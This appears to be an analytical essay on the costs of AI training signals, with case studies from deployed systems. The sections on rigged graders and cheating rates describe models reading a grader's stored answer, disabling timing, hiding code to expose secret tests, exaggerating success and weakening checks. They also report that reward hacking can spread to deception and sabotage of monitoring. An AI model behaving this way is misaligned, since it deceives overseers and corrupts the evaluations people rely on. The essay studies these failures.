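In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated that a typical attempt used 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 over five runs. The $2,400 figure was a forecast for the following year, based on 500,000 tokens per attempt, and it assumed that length would keep growing fivefold a year. The public price of a model includes the seller's profit, so a developer's own costs may be several times lower, and many training tasks are short. With 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, the total would be $10 to $1,000. But attempts at the hardest programming tasks can run to millions of tokens.

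The argument for expensive tasks doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a bad task wastes whatever computation goes into it. But how much a developer should spend on a task depends on how much better a $2,000 task is than a $200 one, which Erdil and colleagues don't measure. The argument therefore doesn't show that developers should spend as much on tasks as on computation, a conclusion that would benefit sellers of tasks.

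### A budget for 1,000 tasks

Suppose a developer wants a model to handle 1,000 kinds of accounting problem that each take an accountant three hours. The developer can buy scored tasks, demonstrations or comparisons. The assumptions below are illustrative, and the time estimates in particular are guesses.

- Accountants earn $100 an hour, the lower end of what Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports for specialists. The developer pays $150.
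- A scored task costs $1,000, including its grader. One replica of the accounting software costs $100,000.
- Without a grader, a task takes one hour to write.
- A demonstration takes three hours to record and one hour for a second accountant to check. The accountants use the real software, so there is no replica.
- For comparisons, an accountant spends two hours ranking five of the model's attempts at each task, which yields ten pairs for training a reward model.
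- Each attempt costs $7.50. Training on scores takes 64 attempts per task, whether the scores come from a grader or a reward model. The budget ignores the cost of running the graders, training the reward model and updating the policy.
- Supervised fine-tuning goes through each demonstration three times. The budget allows 500,000 tokens per demonstration at $15 per million, which is probably far too generous.
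- In later runs, the developer reuses the tasks and demonstrations but buys fresh rankings, because a new model makes different mistakes.

| | Scored tasks | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks | $1,000,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Demonstrating or ranking | none | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Replica | $100,000 | none | $100,000 |
| Computation | $480,000 | $22,500 | $517,500 |
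| **Total for one run** | $1,580,000 | $772,500 | $1,067,500 |
| **Total for five runs** | $3,500,000 | $862,500 | $4,337,500 |

Demonstrations are the cheapest here, but other reasonable prices change the order. With tasks at $200 each, a replica at $20,000 and attempts at $0.50 each, one run of scored training costs $252,000. With tasks at $2,000 each and a replica at $300,000, it costs $2.78 million. If the work required attorneys at $400 an hour instead of accountants, the demonstrations alone would cost $3 million, though scored legal tasks would presumably cost more too.

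The graders score 64,000 attempts in every run. If an accountant spent ten minutes rating each one instead, the ratings would cost $1.6 million per run. A reward model also avoids most of this expense.

Buying a few demonstrations first may make the scored tasks better value. If the model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, 94% of the groups of 64 attempts contain no success, and about $450,000 of the $480,000 spent on computation teaches it nothing under GRPO. At a success rate of 2%, the waste falls to about $130,000. So if 100 demonstrations, costing about $75,000, raised the success rate from 0.1% to 2%, they would save more than four times their cost in the first run. Whether 100 would be enough depends on the model and the task.

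The budget can't show which signal is the best value, because the three would not produce equally capable models. No public source measures how much ability each signal adds per dollar. The Qwen team's comparison of teacher grading with scored training, for instance, counted GPU hours but no human work. A proper test would spend the same amount on each of several copies of one model, using a different signal for each, and compare them on new tasks. Large developers may well have done this privately.

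### Does data cost more than computation?

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computation in 2024. Barber and Denain expect spending on computation to far exceed spending on environments. The two claims are compatible because they refer to different computation.

Zhu and Kang added up the revenue of data companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. They compared it with the cost of computation for the final training runs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. The computation figure leaves out experiments, failed runs and the cost of building data centres. Barber and Denain compared spending on environments with the cost of all the computation a developer uses for research and development. They used the $1 billion or more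 that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on environments over a year, and estimated OpenAI's research and development computation at about $19 billion in 2026.

Both can be right about the same company. If a developer spends $2 billion on computation for research, including $100 million on final runs, and $300 million on human data, then the data costs three times as much as the final runs but only 15% as much as all the computation. The comparison with all computation is more useful for understanding a company's total budget. A developer also uses its data in many experiments before the final run, so it is odd to compare the full cost of the data with the cost of the final runs alone.

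Zhu and Kang's ratio also counts revenue that the data companies earned from customers who trained none of the models on the list. Zhu and Kang report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, largely because of Mercor. This can't be the growth of total spending, since Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, while Mercor's annualised revenue at the end of that year was only $34.6 million, according to Sacra. The 88-fold figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates.

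The two case studies assume a price of $100 per example. Training MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about $500,000 of computation and 140,000 samples. At the assumed price, the samples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computation. But MiniMax did not publish what it paid for them. If it collected existing problems that a program could check, at less than about $3.50 each, the data cost less than the computation. A small project can easily spend more on people than on computation. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, needed only $360 of computation and 600 examples, so the examples would have cost more than the computation even at $1 each.

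For the largest developers, the figures from 2026 support Barber and Denain. Even Sacra's estimate that Mercor receives $3 billion a year from all its customers is less than a sixth of what OpenAI alone is projected to spend on computation for research. Mercor has competitors, and developers also employ their own staff to produce data, so total spending on human work is larger by an unknown amount. Some of that spending goes to computation anyway. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.

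## Evidence from systems in use

The price of a training signal does not include the damage it does when it is wrong. Most evidence of that damage comes from systems already in use, which rarely have a second copy trained on a different signal for comparison. The closest case is a US health-care program, because researchers trained similar programs on other labels.

### Spending as a label for illness

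US health systems offer extra help, such as more nursing time, to patients with complex illnesses, and many use commercial software to find these patients. One widely used program learned from past records to predict how much each patient's care would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with the actual health of patients at a large hospital.

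The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients and did not use race as an input. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Because of unequal access to care, care for a Black patient cost about $1,800 a year less than for a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the label understated how much help Black patients needed. The hospital automatically considered patients with the top 3% of scores for extra help, and 17.7% of those patients were Black. Without the gap in health, the figure would have been 46.5%.

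To test the label, the researchers trained new predictors on the hospital's records and changed only what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. These figures aren't directly comparable with the other two, which come from the commercial program and a simulated correction to it. The difference between the two labels is strong evidence that the label caused much of the problem. Training the program on more patients' records would only have made it better at predicting costs.

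The manufacturer then found the same bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%. New York regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the program, to show that the program did not discriminate.

A program trained on correct labels can also learn a shortcut. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the advocacy group MIRI, describes a program that learned to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. It relied partly on signs of which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, although the program learned the shortcut from existing records and not by trial and error.

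### Thumbs up for flattery

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update three days after it reached all users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

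An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan. The main reward is 1.0 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the predicted user ratings are 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.79 to 0.69. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The ratings could have this effect even if they improved the model's answers to most other questions.

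OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. It did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether people liked the answers. Experiments with over-optimised reward models avoid this problem by checking the policy against a separate judge.

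The evidence that the ratings were at fault is weaker than the evidence that the cost label was. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. OpenAI doesn't report the obvious comparison, with a version of the update trained without the ratings.

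### From a boat race to a rigged grader

In 2016, OpenAI trained a learner to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The learner found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, repeatedly catching fire and hitting other boats. It didn't finish the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

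That learner had no information about what a race was for, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that a language model can exploit a grader even when it can report that the user intended something else. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The grader compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3's code searched the grader's memory for that answer, returned it, and disabled part of the timing, so that it seemed to run almost instantly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered no every time.

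METR also tried different instructions on one task, with 20 runs of each. It counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

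With so few runs, a measured rate of 80% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the differences between the rows mean little. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. METR also had people do its tasks for comparison and paid them more for better scores. It knew of only one who had cheated in this way.

Models get no reward for scoring well on these tests, so METR infers that o3 learned the habit in training. Rogero cites more direct evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory. They found that when a person's instructions conflicted with what the grader rewarded, o3 increasingly did what the grader rewarded as training went on. After a security incident in July 2026, METR likewise found that the OpenAI agents involved had mainly been trying to learn how their evaluation was scored.

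### Rates that depend on the test

The measured rates of cheating vary enormously. The figures for the two Claude models come from Rogero's survey.

| Model | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (early version) | All runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks | 0.7% |
| o3 (early version) | Runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | Roughly 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, in which a model recreates a program without its source code | About 80% |
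| Claude Opus 4.8 | Successful runs on a programming benchmark that retrieved a known solution | 63% |

The same model cheated more than 40 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests this is because RE-Bench showed the model the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder. A low rate may therefore mean only that a test offered few opportunities to cheat. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models the same tasks with built-in shortcuts, and cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating, and that most did not admit it when asked.

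Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

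Rogero reports that cheating also occurs outside tests. The research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of real programming sessions and found that agents frequently exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. In nearly 2% of the transcripts, the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

### A warning, and lower rates

Paul Christiano, who led the backflip experiment, warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, according to Forbes Australia. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

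The cases above show that models game graders. A takeover would require much more, including far more capable models whose habit of gaming graders develops into broader hostility to human control. There is some evidence that the habit can develop this way. Rogero cites Anthropic's finding that a model which learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed reduced the spread to other bad behaviour, for reasons that are still poorly understood. These findings do little to support any predicted date for a takeover.

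Some of the newest models cheat much less often. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a 25-scenario test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that freed up disk space by deleting a file another team was using. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) is the source of the figures for Claude and Grok.

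| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Both Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they may differ from it in size and purpose as well as age, so the table is better evidence of differences between models than of a trend. Results from other studies conflict on whether more capable models cheat more, and Rogero's survey describes them as mixed.

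*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests of two versions of Claude Fable in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When the prompt also mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rates fell to 53% and 7%, so much of the newer model's apparent honesty depended on being told about the test. Fable 5.2 also sometimes misreported the numbers in its own code, which at first made peralice think the grader had wrongly flagged it. The results are tentative and come from a few days' work, as peralice points out.

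METR had warned about this problem in 2025. If developers use a monitor to catch cheating and then penalise the model for it, training also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR thinks it is safer to use the monitor to find flaws in the grader and then fix them. Developers who buy carefully checked tasks are partly paying for this work. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR would be more worried if visible misbehaviour suddenly fell.

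### Scores from a proof checker

Mathematics has a grader that is much harder to fool. In the programming language Lean, a proof is code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the previous ones, so a confident tone or an invented statistic doesn't affect the result.

Google DeepMind used Lean to provide the score for AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). The training had several stages:

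1. A network learned to predict text, mostly code and mathematics.
2. It then imitated about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. A language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these, using a search like AlphaZero's, and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted.
4. For an especially hard problem, it generated many variants, including easier ones, and trained on those before returning to the original.

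Easier variants of a problem can give a system its first successes to learn from. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

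Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. This hardly mattered in training, because AlphaProof could still practise on mistranslated problems. At the competition, a mistranslation could have led it to solve the wrong problem, so experts translated the questions by hand.

AlphaProof is good evidence that training on an exact score can teach a system to do much more than copy proofs. But AlphaProof also relied on human proofs for its first successes and on human problems for most of its practice.

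### Mathematical results in 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof, which shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, mathematicians working with AI proved that this can happen without an outside force, and AI also contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

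These results show that AI systems can help produce important new mathematics, but they are weaker evidence about which training signal made this possible. The ability could have come from training on checked proofs, from the mathematical papers in pretraining, or from the huge number of attempts the agents made while working on the problem. OpenAI has publicly described only its general recipe for training ChatGPT models, in which correctness is one of many rewards.

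It is also unclear how much of the Navier–Stokes method the agents came up with themselves. According to a September report in Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also from September, was of a result that mathematicians had already proved in the 1990s. Dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, took 11 days to write a complete version for a proof checker. The check was as exact as it would be for a new theorem, but the agents could follow a known strategy.

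Progress has been slower where no such checker exists. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in code and mathematics. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One would expect this pattern if scores were responsible for much of the recent progress. But code and mathematics also have enormous collections of written solutions, and developers have strong commercial reasons to concentrate on code, so the pattern alone can't prove that scores were responsible.

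### Mixed signals and missing reports

OpenAI trains ChatGPT models on demonstrations and then with rewards for being correct, helpful and safe, following OpenAI's rules, and pleasing users. A fault could therefore come from either stage or from a mix of rewards.

A habit learned in one training stage can also carry over into another. Rogero recounts how several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins in 2026. OpenAI had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them more often, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to fine-tune new models. The new models could therefore learn from demonstrations a habit that began with the reward model's scores, and someone who looked only at the later training data would have misidentified its source.

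Companies also control much of what outsiders learn. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026), which Anthropic could review and edit, called the model a substantial step forward on tasks that a program can check. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four companies that agreed to take part. According to Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents overstepped their tasks or deceived the people in charge of them. Without the total number of tasks the agents carried out, readers can't tell whether such incidents are common or very rare. Success rates are also hard to judge, because companies have little reason to announce the famous problems their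 agents failed to solve.

Some failures are also easier to find than others. An agent that rewrites its grader leaves the evidence in its code, and millions of users can notice a chatbot's flattery within days. The health-care program predicted what it was trained to predict, and researchers found its bias only when they compared its scores with the patients' medical records. Reward hacking may therefore make up a larger share of known failures than of all failures.
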